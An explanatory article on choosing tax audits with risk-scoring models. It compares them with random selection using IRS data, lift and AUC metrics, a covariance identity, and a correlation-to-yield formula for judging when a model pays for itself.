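# When a Risk-Scoring Model Is Worth Using to Select Audits: Random Selection as the Baseline and the Effect of Accuracy on Yield

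## How tax audits are selected and how risk scores are judged

A tax audit, which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls an examination, is a check of a tax return against the taxpayer's records. The resulting adjustment is the difference between the tax the examiner finds the taxpayer owes and the tax the taxpayer reported. Tax authorities have staff for only a small fraction of the audits they could do, so many use a statistical model to give each return a risk score and audit the highest-scoring returns first. The IRS has scored individual returns since 1971 and also audits some returns drawn at random, which makes it unusually well suited to comparing risk scoring with random selection.

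### Why most returns go unaudited

In fiscal year 2025 the IRS opened about 307,000 audits of individuals, according to figures from its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), cited in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026) puts the number of individual returns processed that year at almost 162.8 million, or roughly 530 for every audit. The ratio is approximate because most audits concern an earlier year's return. Audit rates rise steeply with income. For tax year 2021 the IRS audited 6.6% of individuals who reported $10 million or more and 0.9% of those who reported between $1 million and $5 million, according to the *Compliance presence* section of its annual Data Book.

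Staff time limits the number of audits a tax authority can carry out, which is called its audit capacity and is often given as a share of all returns. The IRS had 27,217 examination and collection staff at the end of fiscal 2024 and 19,612 a year later. Its division for small businesses and the self-employed opened no audits from March 2025 to the end of fiscal 2025. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses an audit capacity of 0.644% in its simulations, the average coverage from 2010 to 2014.

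Computers deal with many of the easier errors before anyone opens an audit. One IRS program compares returns with what employers, banks and brokers report, and it closed 987,460 cases in fiscal 2025, about twice the number of audits. Audits matter most where no third party reports anything, as with a sole proprietor's cash receipts. TIGTA's *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020) cites an IRS estimate of 55% net misreporting for income with little or no outside reporting and no withholding.

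### One return, from filing to payment

IRS computers check the arithmetic on every individual return and calculate a Discriminant Function (DIF) score. A return with a high score goes to staff called classifiers, who read it before any audit starts and either mark the items worth examining or accept the return as filed. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explained in an early report, *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, that classifiers can see attachments the computer could not and usually do not do the audit themselves.

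Most of the IRS's newer compliance tools still produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to go ahead, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This makes the score harder to judge, because audit results also reflect the human classifiers' choices. In its early report, GAO already wanted the IRS to measure how much influence the classifiers had.

If the plumber's return is selected for audit, an examiner reviews it by letter, by interview or in a visit to the business. The IRS generally has three years from the filing date to do this. The examiner either closes the case without a change or recommends additional tax. The plumber can agree or appeal. Once the matter is settled, the IRS assesses any additional tax, which makes it a debt. If the plumber doesn't pay, collection staff pursue it.

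The detected yield of an audit is the additional tax the IRS assesses, and the recovered yield is the amount the taxpayer eventually pays. If the IRS assesses $5,000 and the plumber only ever pays $3,000, the detected yield is $5,000 and the recovered yield is $3,000. Nationally, examiners recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax in fiscal 2025, while the IRS counted $6.5 billion of revenue from examinations. The second figure is 24% of the first, but that percentage is not a recovery rate, because much of the money received in a year comes from audits of earlier years, and the IRS records revenue from appeals and from collecting old debts under other headings.

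### Judgement, rules, models and lots

Before the IRS scored returns, it relied on examiners' judgement to choose which ones to audit. According to TIGTA, hundreds of its most experienced examiners sorted through millions of returns by hand each year. This took them away from audits, different examiners applied different standards, and they never got through all the returns.

In 1963 the IRS tried a computer system that selected returns using fixed rules based on examiners' experience. It selected more returns than the staff could audit. Rules alone have this weakness whenever audit capacity is limited, because they don't rank the returns they flag. The IRS still uses rules in combination with other methods. For refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax, it applies rules that draw on child-custody records and on Social Security data linking parents to newborns.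 A model then scores the returns that break a rule, and the IRS ranks them, as GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes.

The DIF score, introduced in 1971, is a predictive model based on a modified form of linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that long predates modern machine learning. The method uses past audits, divided into returns that needed a change and returns that did not, to find a weight for each line of the return so that the weighted sum separates the two groups as sharply as possible. A new return's score is the weighted sum of its own entries. The IRS keeps the formulas secret. The score grades the return as a whole and does not identify suspicious lines, which is one reason classifiers are still needed. TIGTA has questioned how well the ranking performs, and the IRS rejects its analysis. DIF accounted for 45% of the about one million field audits of individuals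 that the small-business division closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2018. The rest came from special projects, such as those on offshore accounts and dubious return preparers, and from random selection.

Random selection means choosing returns by lot, so the expected yield per audit equals the pool's average. The IRS does this through its National Research Program (NRP), which accounted for 9% of those field audits. The program groups returns by income and credits claimed, then draws at random within each group. It audits some groups at higher rates than others, so analysts must reweight the results to describe taxpayers in general. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas operational audits, which the IRS selects for risk, cover only particular issues.

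The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally and to build the DIF formulas. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) points out that the IRS does not use operational audits to build these formulas. The IRS therefore needs random audits to rank returns by risk.

Henderson and colleagues put the size of this sample at around 15,000 returns a year. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that it had shrunk to about 4,000 by tax year 2017, and that the IRS has used machine-learning models to help select it since tax year 2020. For 2021, the IRS chose only 1,500 returns at random, from subgroups that covered the whole population, and picked another 2,500 because a model predicted a large tax change.

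### Counting hits and dollars

A hypothetical pool of 1,000 tax returns illustrates the measures used to judge a risk score. In this pool, 100 returns understate the tax, by $3,000 on average, and the other 900 are correct. The base rate, which is the share of returns that an audit would correct upwards, is 10%, and the average adjustment across the pool is $300. The tax authority can audit 50 returns.

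Suppose a tax agency can audit 50 returns from a pool in which 10% are understated (the base rate), by $3,000 each on average. If it selects them at random, it can expect to find 5 understated returns and $15,000. Suppose it instead audits the 50 returns with the highest risk scores and finds 20 understated ones, worth $2,000 each. The hit rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of audited returns that need a correction, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. The no-change rate is the remaining 60%. Lift is the score's result divided by the result of random selection from the same pool, and it can be measured in hits or in money. The lift in hits is 40% over 10%, or 4. The lift in money is $800 per audit over $300, or about 2.7, which is lower because this score tends to find smaller errors. A lift below 1 would mean that the score did worse than chance. An oracle, an imaginary selector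 with perfect information about every return, would hit every time, so the highest possible lift in hits at this base rate is 10.

TIGTA found that over fiscal years 2014 to 2018, the average assessment was $15,185 in DIF audits and $5,952 in NRP audits. The ratio of 2.6 is only roughly comparable to a lift, because the NRP average isn't adjusted for the groups that the program oversamples, NRP examiners examine each return more thoroughly, and classifiers have already screened out some of the returns selected by DIF.

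The hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit. Black and colleagues counted understatements of more than $200, while the IRS, in developing DIF, counts tax changes above its own threshold. Mail audits are a bigger problem because many taxpayers never reply. When the IRS is still holding the refund, it closes such a case as a "change" and keeps the money. If 30 people in 100 audits don't answer and examiners find nothing wrong with 20 of the other 70, the official no-change rate is 20%, but the rate among those who answered is 29%. GAO reports that non-response closed between 25% and 36% of the audits chosen by the refundable-credit system in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. A score that picks more people who don't answer letters could therefore have a higher measured hit rate.

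### Why 90% accuracy can mean nothing

Overall accuracy is the share of all returns that a model labels correctly, as understated or as fine. It is the measure that newcomers reach for first, and it misleads badly when few returns are wrong. A model that flags nobody is right about the 900 correct returns and wrong about the other 100. It is 90% accurate and finds no tax at all. The same pool under three policies looks like this:

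| | Flag nobody | Draw 50 lots | Audit the 50 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understated returns found | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Detected yield | $0 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Correct returns flagged | 0 | 45 | 30 |
| Understated returns missed | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 86% | 89% |

The useful score's overall accuracy is one percentage point lower than that of the useless model, which flags no returns. This is because the useful score produces 30 false alarms and only 20 hits, and overall accuracy counts a wasted audit and a missed understatement as equal errors. Overall accuracy is close to worthless for choosing audits unless it is reported with the base rate and the number of flagged returns.

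AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem because it measures how well the scores rank returns, not how many labels are right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen understated return has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, two understated returns might have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an understated return with a correct one, and the understated return has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But AUC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking, including the many low-scoring returns that nobody will audit.

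Some models predict the size of the adjustment, and their accuracy is usually measured by R-squared. It compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the average adjustment for every return. For example, three returns have true adjustments of $0, $1,000 and $2,000, and a model predicts $500, $1,000 and $1,500. Its squared errors add up to 500,000, against 2,000,000 from predicting the average, so R-squared is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. A second model predicts $0, $100 and $200. Its R-squared is about −1, which is worse than predicting the average, yet it puts the three returns in the right order and would lead to the same audits. Getting the scale wrong lowers a model's R-squared but does no harm if the authority only wants a ranking.

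Random selection needs no model and yields the pool's average adjustment per audit, $300 in the example. To be worth using, a risk score must yield more than that per audit from the few returns the authority can examine, and the extra money that taxpayers actually pay must cover the cost of building and running the score. This is hard to check because ordinary audit files record outcomes only for returns that somebody chose to audit, a problem known as selective labels. An authority that already has a working method, its incumbent selection, must also compare the score with that method, which is often harder to beat than random selection.

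## Why random selection is the minimum a model must beat

A tax authority with a fixed number of audits can always choose returns at random, which requires only a list of returns and a random-number generator. The expected yield of each audit is then the average yield across all the returns on the list, whether many taxpayers owe a little or a few owe a lot.

If a model finds less tax than random selection would, the authority has paid for the model and lost tax as well, so it would do better to select returns at random. This argument assumes that an audit costs the same however the authority chose the return, and that the authority's goal in auditing is yield. Most defences of low-yield models dispute one of those assumptions.

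Suppose 100 returns in a pool of 1,000 understate the tax by €5,000 each, the other 900 are correct, and the authority can audit 50. Auditing 50 returns at random would find 5 understated ones on average and recover €25,000, or €500 per audit. If a model selects 50 returns and only 3 are understated, the audits recover €15,000, or €300 each. The model's hit rate is 6% and the base rate is 10%, so its lift, the ratio of the two, is 0.6. The authority is €10,000 worse off than it would be on average with random selection, before counting the cost of building the model.

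In a simulation using real tax data, a model found far more money than random selection. Henderson and colleagues used the IRS's random-audit results for 2006 to 2014 to simulate 600 audits a year. Selecting every return at random found $12.7 million, with a no-change rate of 53.1%. The highest-earning method predicted each adjustment with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and audited the returns with the largest predictions. It found $43.6 million, with a no-change rate of 36.5%, even though its first two years of audits were random because it had no results to learn from yet. That was 3.4 times as much money as random selection found, but only about 1.4 times as many returns that needed a change.

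### The gain per audit as a covariance

A little algebra gives the exact difference in yield between selecting audits with a model and selecting them at random. Let Y be the adjustment an audit of a return would find, and let A be 1 if the authority audits the return and 0 if it doesn't. E[ ] is the average over the whole pool, and P(A) is the share of returns the authority audits.

The product AY equals the adjustment for an audited return and zero for every other return. Its average over the pool is therefore the total yield divided by the number of returns. Dividing that by the share audited gives the yield per audit:

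E[Y | audited] = E[AY] / P(A)

The covariance of Y and A measures whether audits tend to go to returns with larger adjustments. By definition it is

Cov(Y, A) = E[AY] − E[Y] × P(A)

Rearranging the definition gives E[AY] = Cov(Y, A) + E[Y] × P(A). Putting this into the first equation and subtracting the pool average leaves

E[Y | audited] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, A) / P(A)

P(A) is always positive, so the model beats the lottery exactly when the covariance is positive. In the example, E[AY] is €15,000 / 1,000 = €15, and E[Y] × P(A) is €500 × 0.05 = €25, so the covariance is −€10. Dividing by P(A) gives −€200, the difference between the model's €300 per audit and the lottery's €500. The authority is therefore paying for a model that does worse than a lottery. The covariance under random selection averages zero over many draws, although it will be somewhat above or below zero in any single draw.

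Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the same identity for surveys, where A marks the people who answered, and traced it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. It is exact and needs no assumption about how anyone made the selection, so it covers a neural network and an inspector's hunch equally well. Meng also rewrote it as a product of three terms, where f is the share selected:

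gain per audit = correlation of Y and A × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation of Y

The standard deviation of the adjustments in the example is €1,500 and the square root is about 4.36, which gives a product of roughly €6,540. A correlation of only −0.03 therefore lowers the yield by €200 per audit, while a correlation of +0.03 raises it from €500 to €700. When audit capacity is small, a correlation that most analysts would dismiss can change the yield by 40%. Even the oracle's correlation would be only 0.69, because it would select just 50 of the 100 understated returns.

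Statisticians use the same baseline in medicine and marketing. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) defines a curve called the targeting operator characteristic, which is the average benefit among the top-ranked share of people minus the average benefit in the whole population. If an audit is the treatment and the adjustment is the benefit, the curve gives the gain per audit over random selection at each audit capacity. It is zero everywhere for a score unrelated to the benefit, and it is zero for any score when everyone is treated.

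A score can therefore beat the lottery at one capacity and lose to it at another. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) similarly notes that when the curves of two competing rankings cross, the better ranking depends on how many people the budget covers. The paper also reports a single average over all capacities, on a scale where random targeting scores zero and the best possible ranking scores one. That average is a poor guide for tax audits. In the example, a lottery finds 53% as much tax as the oracle when averaged over every capacity from zero to the whole pool, but only 10% as much at the 5% the authority can audit.

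### Three meanings of "worse than random"

People call a model worse than random for three reasons. Its AUC may be below 0.5, which means that understated returns tend to score lower than correct ones across the whole pool. Its hit rate may be below the base rate, which means that audited returns need correction less often than returns in general. Or its yield per audit may be below the pool average. Only the third means that the authority would collect more by choosing audits at random.

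The table gives four invented scores, each used to choose 50 returns. For the first two, all 100 understatements are €5,000, as before. For the last two, 10 taxpayers understate by €41,000 and 90 by €1,000, so the pool average is still €500.

| Selection | AUC | Hit rate | Yield per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.50 | 10% | €500 |
| Bad at the top, good below | 0.95 | 6% | €300 |
| Good at the top, inverted below | 0.20 | 40% | €2,000 |
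| Finds only small errors | 0.58 | 40% | €400 |
| Finds few errors, one of them large | 0.49 | 6% | €860 |

The score with an AUC of 0.95 puts 47 correct returns and 3 understated ones in its top 50, then the other 97 understated returns, then the remaining correct ones. Its ranking is excellent except in the top 50, the only part the authority uses. The score with an AUC of 0.20 has 20 understated returns in its top 50 and the other 80 at the bottom. This could happen if a model had learned to recognise one kind of evasion but treated another kind as a sign of honesty. Its AUC is very poor, but auditing its top 50 finds four times as much tax as random selection. In the last two rows, every return below the top 50 is in random order.

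Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation*, give a more extreme example from organ transplants. One donor heart is available for 100 patients, whose benefit from it ranges from 1 to 100. A model ranks 99 of them correctly but puts the patient who would benefit least in first place. Its concordance index, which extends AUC to outcomes that vary by degree, is 0.98, yet the heart goes to the worst candidate. They also prove that if all that is known about a model is that its concordance index is high, no method of picking one candidate can guarantee a better result than random selection. Because the proof concerns the worst possible model with a given index, it doesn't show that high-scoring models usually fail at the top of the ranking, but an authority still has to check the top separately.

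Hit rate and yield also rank models differently on real data. In simulations by Black and colleagues, a random forest that predicted who underpaid had a no-change rate of 3.5% and found $3.05 billion, while a linear discriminant model had a no-change rate of 12.8% and found $6.07 billion. So whether a model passes can depend on the measure. GAO reports that the IRS judges its refundable-credit system mainly by the no-change rate but judged a pilot of a new scoring model by revenue.

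A no-change rate also means little without the base rate. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) found that the IRS's current selection models had led to a high percentage of no-change audits. That is a fair complaint about waste, but it doesn't establish that random selection would do better. In the 1,000-return pool, a model with an 80% no-change rate would have twice the hit rate of random selection. In Henderson and colleagues' sample, a 60% no-change rate would be worse than random.

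### Reversing a bad model

A reliably wrong model can be useful, because the authority can audit the returns with the lowest scores. *Feature Analysis of Encrypted Malicious Traffic* (2023) shows more generally that swapping the two labels of a model with an AUC of x below 0.5 raises its AUC to 1 − x, so no yes-or-no classifier is effectively worse than a coin flip.

On some datasets, reversing a model's output works perfectly. Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020), in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, studied "exclusive-or" problems, in which the answer is true when two inputs differ and false when they match. Suppose a model trains on three of the four possible cases and has to predict the fourth, in which both inputs are 0. The two most similar cases each differ from it in one input, and both are true, so the model predicts true, but the right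 answer is false. The same happens whichever case is left out. On larger versions of the problem, a simple method called naive Bayes got every held-out case wrong, and reversing its output made it right every time.

In the same experiments, another model, a small neural network, was more than 90% accurate when the researchers split the data into a few large blocks for testing, but well below 50% accurate when they used many small blocks. The decision to reverse its predictions would therefore have depended on how the researchers set up the test.

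For audits, reversing a score works if its whole ranking is upside down and stays that way. In the table, the score with an AUC of 0.20 has 80 understated returns at the bottom, so auditing its 50 lowest-scoring returns would find an understatement every time. If the authority reversed the score with an AUC of 0.95, it would find nothing, because the lowest-scoring returns are all correct.

Often a model performs badly only at the top of its ranking, and the scores below that carry no information. The most the authority can then do is exclude the 50 flagged returns and select at random from the other 950. Those contain 97 understated returns, so the hit rate rises from 10% to 97/950, or 10.2%, and 50 audits would bring in about €25,500 on average instead of €25,000. Even if none of the flagged returns had been understated, the hit rate among the rest would have been only 10.5%.

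The covariance identity explains why so little is left to gain. Avoiding the flagged returns reverses the sign of the covariance, but the divisor is now the share of returns the model did not flag:

E[Y | not flagged] − E[Y] = −Cov(Y, A) / (1 − P(A))

The model loses €10 / 0.05 = €200 per audit, while avoiding its choices gains €10 / 0.95, or about €10.50. The gain is only one nineteenth of the loss because a short list of bad audit targets provides almost no information about everyone else. At the 0.644% capacity that Black and colleagues used for the IRS, the gain would be about 1/154 of the loss.

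The bad result may be due to chance. Fifty audits chosen at random from this pool would find 3 or fewer understated returns about 24% of the time, so one such result is weak evidence that the model is worse than random. If the result was bad luck, reversing the model would do no better than random selection.

The test itself can also produce an AUC below 0.5. Cross-validation, a standard test, splits the data into blocks and scores each block with a model trained on the rest. If one block happens to contain many positive cases, its training data contain fewer, so the model gives the whole block lower scores. Combining the blocks into one ranking then puts too many positive cases near the bottom. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, ran cross-validation on pure noise, where the AUC should be 0.5, and sometimes got less than 0.3. Calculating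 the AUC within each block and averaging the results removes the problem. This bias mainly affects small datasets with weak signals, so a pilot with a few dozen audits is more exposed to it than a national audit file.

When a coding error causes a low AUC, reversal is the right fix. An IBM support page describes a user of its SPSS statistics software who got an AUC of 0.260. The user had set the program to treat larger test values as evidence for the condition. If smaller values actually indicate the condition, the score works and the setting is wrong. A good audit model would produce the same kind of result if an analyst coded "no change" as 1 and "change" as 0.

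A model can drift out of date as taxpayers, tax law and the economy change, because patterns that used to indicate an understatement may fade or switch direction. GAO found that the IRS had not updated some risk scores in its refundable-credit system since 2001. Retraining an outdated model deals with the cause of its errors, while reversing it fits it to this year's error, which may not last. TIGTA has recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine its selection models, which would also help it notice drift.

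Anyone who proposes reversing the rule should therefore specify the reversed rule in advance and test it on new returns, including a random sample of those with low scores. Ordinary audit files don't contain this evidence, because nobody audited the low-scoring returns under the original model.

### Other defences of a low-yield model

The simplest defence of a model that finds less per audit than random selection is that its audits cost less, but the model must still beat random selection among returns that staff can check equally cheaply. Suppose a field audit of a randomly selected return finds €500 and costs €400 in staff time, while a model selects returns that staff can check by letter, finding €300 at a cost of €50. The model's net yield is €250 per audit, against €100 for random selection, and the authority can do eight letter audits for the cost of one field audit. But the authority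 could also send letters to randomly chosen taxpayers whose returns cost €50 to check.

The defence should also rest on money the authority receives, because many taxpayers ignore letters. According to a figure cited by Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), 40% of recipients respond to neither the IRS's mail-audit notices nor the formal notice of additional tax that follows. The researchers suggest that many taxpayers don't regard a letter as a genuine audit.

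An authority may also have aims besides revenue, such as a legal duty to check a certain kind of claim. A selection method that does poorly on one narrow measure may make sense once an evaluator counts all of those aims. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues call this problem "omitted payoff bias" in *Refining public policies with machine learning* (2024), and they found it a weak defence of how Italy selected sole proprietors for audit. Italian law tells the revenue agency to pursue the fullest possible compliance, which the researchers, after consulting its officials, interpreted as detecting evasion and recovering the money. Individual auditors have no authority to choose other goals. Dropping the tenth of audits with the lowest predicted evasion would have reduced detected evasion by 3.1% and recovered evasion by 2.8%, so those audits did not make up for low detection with high recovery.

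A model that yields no more than random selection may still be worth using if it serves another aim, but someone has to name that aim and measure it. If the law requires checks on a certain credit, the model should be compared with random selection among the returns that claim it. If the aim is deterrence, the model's audits must improve later reporting by more than random audits would, since random audits deter people too.

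A weak model might also be defended on the grounds that its audits produce new data, and a later version trained on that data might recover this year's loss. Henderson and colleagues tested several methods that deliberately explore, including one that set aside some audits for random selection and another that favoured returns whose adjustment was hard to predict. None found more tax over the nine years than always auditing the returns with the largest predicted adjustments, and the differences among the best methods were within the margin of uncertainty. The researchers caution that a larger pool might need more exploration. They also found that adding results from non-random audits to the training data helped, which gives this defence some support.

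Random audits also produce training data, and they are drawn from the whole pool. In the 1,000-return example, a supporter of the weak model would have to show that its 50 audits provide more useful training data for the next model than 50 random ones, and that the extra information is worth over €10,000.

### When inspectors already beat the lottery

If the authority already has a better method than random selection, a model must beat that method too. Suppose inspectors choosing from the same 1,000 returns would find 12 understated ones in 50 audits, worth €60,000, while a new model would find 8, worth €40,000. The model would look successful if compared only with random selection, with a lift of 1.6, but replacing the inspectors with it would reduce the yield by €20,000.

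In terms of the identity, the pool average cancels out when the authority compares two methods with the same capacity:

model's yield per audit − inspectors' yield per audit = [Cov(Y, A for the model) − Cov(Y, A for the inspectors)] / P(A)

A model must therefore have a positive covariance to be worth using for yield, but to replace the current selection method, it needs a larger covariance than that method has. Comparison with random selection is still a useful first screen, and it applies to the current method too, because an authority that has never compared its inspectors' results with those of random selection can't assume they are better.

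A risk score can probably beat random selection and still have weaker results than other ways of choosing audits. GAO's 1999 report *Tax Administration* covered 1.1 million audits of returns received from 1992 to 1994. The IRS had selected 59% of them with its DIF score and the rest from other sources. The audits from other sources generally had lower no-change rates and led examiners to recommend more tax, although later figures for DIF and random audits suggest that DIF does better than chance. The comparison between DIF and the other sources doesn't prove that DIF was the worse method, since the other sources included projects aimed at known problems and didn't draw on the same pool of returns.

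A model that selects audits less well than inspectors do may still beat random selection. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Senegal in which audits selected by an algorithm detected 89% less evasion than audits selected by inspectors, but that comparison does not show how randomly selected audits would have done.

A model that is worse than inspectors at selecting audits overall may still be able to improve their list. Battaglini and colleagues estimated that dropping the tenth of Italian audits with the lowest predicted evasion, and replacing them with audits of average predicted evasion, would raise detected evasion by 6.5% and recovered evasion by 7.4%. The model only has to identify the audits to drop, not find good replacements. But the estimate assumes the replacements would resemble the average return the agency audits,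 which is a higher standard than the average return in the country.

### What random audits offer besides yield

Even an authority with an excellent model has a reason to keep some random audits, because they measure how much tax goes unpaid. The covariance that makes a model profitable also makes its audits unrepresentative. In the table, the score with a 40% hit rate yields €2,000 per audit. Multiplying that average by the 1,000 returns would give an estimate of €2 million in unpaid tax, four times the true figure of €500,000. Meng's identity was originally meant to quantify this kind of error.

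In a simulation by Henderson and colleagues, always auditing the returns with the largest predicted adjustments gave estimates of the average adjustment that were off by 16.4%, even though the method used the model's predictions for unaudited returns. Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the error to 6.1%. Henderson and colleagues also designed a method that selects returns at random but gives riskier ones a higher, known probability, then weights each result to correct for that probability. One version found $40.5 million, 3.2 times as much as purely random selection, and its estimates had no built-in bias. Those estimates varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 24.5% compared with 14.7% for purely random selection.

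This kind of correction requires knowing each return's chance of selection, so good records matter when a model helps choose the measurement sample. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the IRS had not finished documenting the models it uses to select the sample for its random-audit program. GAO warned that the agency could have trouble applying the models consistently.

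Random audits are also unpredictable. A tax preparer who works out what raises a model's risk score can keep clients' returns below the cutoff, but can't avoid random selection this way. At current US levels, this advantage is mostly theoretical. The IRS chose 1,500 returns purely at random for tax year 2021, roughly one in 100,000, which is unlikely to deter anyone who has learned to avoid the model.

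However, random audits fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. An authority can limit both this burden and the lost revenue by choosing only a few returns at random. In the example, if a score yields €2,000 per audit, choosing 5 of the 50 audits at random instead costs about €7,500 of the €100,000 that the score would have yielded.

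## How prediction accuracy determines audit yield

The covariance identity gives a model's gain over random selection once the authority has the audit results. An authority deciding whether to build a model needs an estimate beforehand, so it must assume how scores and adjustments vary together. The simplest assumption is that they are jointly normal, which means each follows a bell curve and the average adjustment rises in a straight line with the score. Real adjustments don't follow this pattern, and the resulting error can be large, but the assumption gives a formula that can be worked out by hand.

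### From correlation to yield

The formula uses these quantities:

- N is the number of returns in the pool, and q is the share of them that the authority audits.
- μ is the average adjustment across the pool, and σ is the standard deviation of the adjustments, a measure of how much they differ between returns.
- ρ is the correlation between scores and adjustments. It is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for a useless one, and negative for one that tends to rank large adjustments low.
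- z is the cutoff score for an audit, in standard deviations above the average score. It depends only on q, and is 2.33 if the authority audits the top 1%.
- φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, which is e^(−z²/2) / √(2π).

Suppose an analyst rescales the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If scores and adjustments are jointly normal, the average adjustment among returns with score x is

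E[Y | score = x] = μ + ρσx

The authority audits every return that scores above z. On a bell curve, the average score of those returns is φ(z)/q. Putting this in place of x gives

yield per audit = μ + ρσφ(z)/q

There are Nq audits, so

total yield = N[qμ + ρσφ(z)]

Random selection would find Nqμ, and the model adds Nρσφ(z).

For example, a tax authority might be able to audit 10,000 (1%) of 1,000,000 returns, whose adjustments average €500 with a standard deviation of €2,000. At this capacity φ(z) is 0.0267. Dividing by the 1% audit rate shows that the audited returns score on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the yield per audit is €500 + €5,330 × ρ. With ρ = 0 this is €500, the same as random selection. With ρ = −0.05 it is about €233, so even a slight negative correlation reduces the yield by more than half. With ρ = 0.3 it is about €2,100, or €21 million in total.

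Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the adjustment, whereas Meng's identity uses the correlation between the yes-or-no decision to audit and the adjustment. The second correlation is smaller because turning a score into a decision discards most of the score's detail. At 1% capacity it is 0.27 times ρ, so a score with ρ = 0.3 produces audit decisions whose correlation with the adjustment is only 0.08.

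Animal and plant breeders use the same formula to predict how much the next generation will improve if they breed only from the best candidates. *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* credits the main mathematical results to Cochran and notes that breeders call the formula and its extensions the breeders' equation. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the expected improvement as kσρ, where k, the "intensity of selection", is φ(z)/q. Cattle breeders also divide by the time between generations to get the gain per year, as *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* explains.

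Personnel psychologists apply the same reasoning to hiring. In the 1940s, Hubert Brogden used it to put a money value on employment tests, with ρ as the correlation between test scores and job performance and σ as the spread in the value of employees' work. A tax authority choosing returns to audit has the same problem as an employer choosing among applicants, except that it is looking for the least compliant returns.

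### What a better score is worth

Yield rises linearly with ρ. In the example, each 0.01 increase in ρ brings in €53 more per audit and €533,000 more in total, whether the model starts at 0.05 or at 0.5. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore adds about €5.3 million.

Analysts who report R-squared can easily miss how much a weak model is worth. For a well-calibrated model, R-squared is ρ², so raising it from 0 to 0.01 raises ρ from 0 to 0.1. That is worth €5.3 million, as much as raising R-squared from 0.09 to 0.16, which also raises ρ by 0.1.

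The value of accuracy also depends on how many returns the authority can audit:

| Share audited | Yield per audit at ρ = 0.3 | Extra yield per audit at ρ = 0.4 | Extra yield in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €2,520 | €673 | €0.7 million |
| 1% | €2,100 | €533 | €5.3 million |
| 10% | €1,550 | €351 | €35.1 million |
| 50% | €980 | €160 | €79.8 million |
| 100% | €500 | €0 | €0 |

Accuracy raises the yield per audit most when the authority can do few audits, because it can then audit only the highest-ranked cases. The total gain is still small, because there are few audits to improve. It peaks when the authority audits half the pool and falls to zero when it audits everyone, because it no longer selects whom to audit.

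An authority can also find more tax by doing more audits. The next return on the list scores almost exactly z, so auditing it finds on average

marginal yield = μ + ρσz

Differentiating the total yield with respect to the number of audits gives the same result. With ρ = 0.3, the marginal audit yields about €1,900, less than the €2,100 average because it comes from the bottom of the selected group. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 adds €5.3 million, and at €1,900 per audit the same gain would take about 2,800 more audits. The exact figure is nearer 2,860 because each additional audit yields less further down the list.

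Battaglini and colleagues cite an official estimate that an Italian audit costs roughly €1,700. At that rate, 2,860 audits would cost about €4.9 million. Improving the model is the cheaper way to find the extra tax if it costs less than that.

### The accuracy that pays for a model

Suppose a model costs €1 million a year to build and run. It breaks even against random selection when the yield it adds equals its cost:

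Nρσφ(z) = cost, so ρ = cost / (Nσφ(z))

In the example, the denominator is €53.3 million, which gives a break-even correlation of about 0.019. A model with that correlation explains less than 0.04% of the variance in adjustments, and most analysts would discard it. The authority would need about 11,000 random audits, more than it can do in a year, to distinguish the correlation from zero at the usual 5% significance level.

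The threshold is this low because the model's cost is spread over many audits whose results vary widely. With 1,000 audits instead of 10,000, the break-even correlation would be 0.15. With 10,000 audits, the break-even correlation would be 0.038 if taxpayers paid only half of what auditors assessed, however the authority selected the returns. If inspectors already choose returns with a correlation of 0.2, the model must reach 0.219 to justify replacing them, assuming the inspectors' time costs nothing.

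### Better predictions or more audits

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derives the same yield formula for a government that gives a scarce benefit, such as tutoring or a vaccine, to the people it expects to help most. Perdomo then compares the gain from serving more people with the gain from predicting better. The first gain divided by the second is the prediction-access ratio. When it is above 1, a small increase in capacity adds more benefit than an equal increase in ρ.

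Where capacity is below 5%, Perdomo proves that for increases of equal size the ratio lies between a quarter of the following expression and the whole of it:

(1/q) × (μ/(σz) + ρ)

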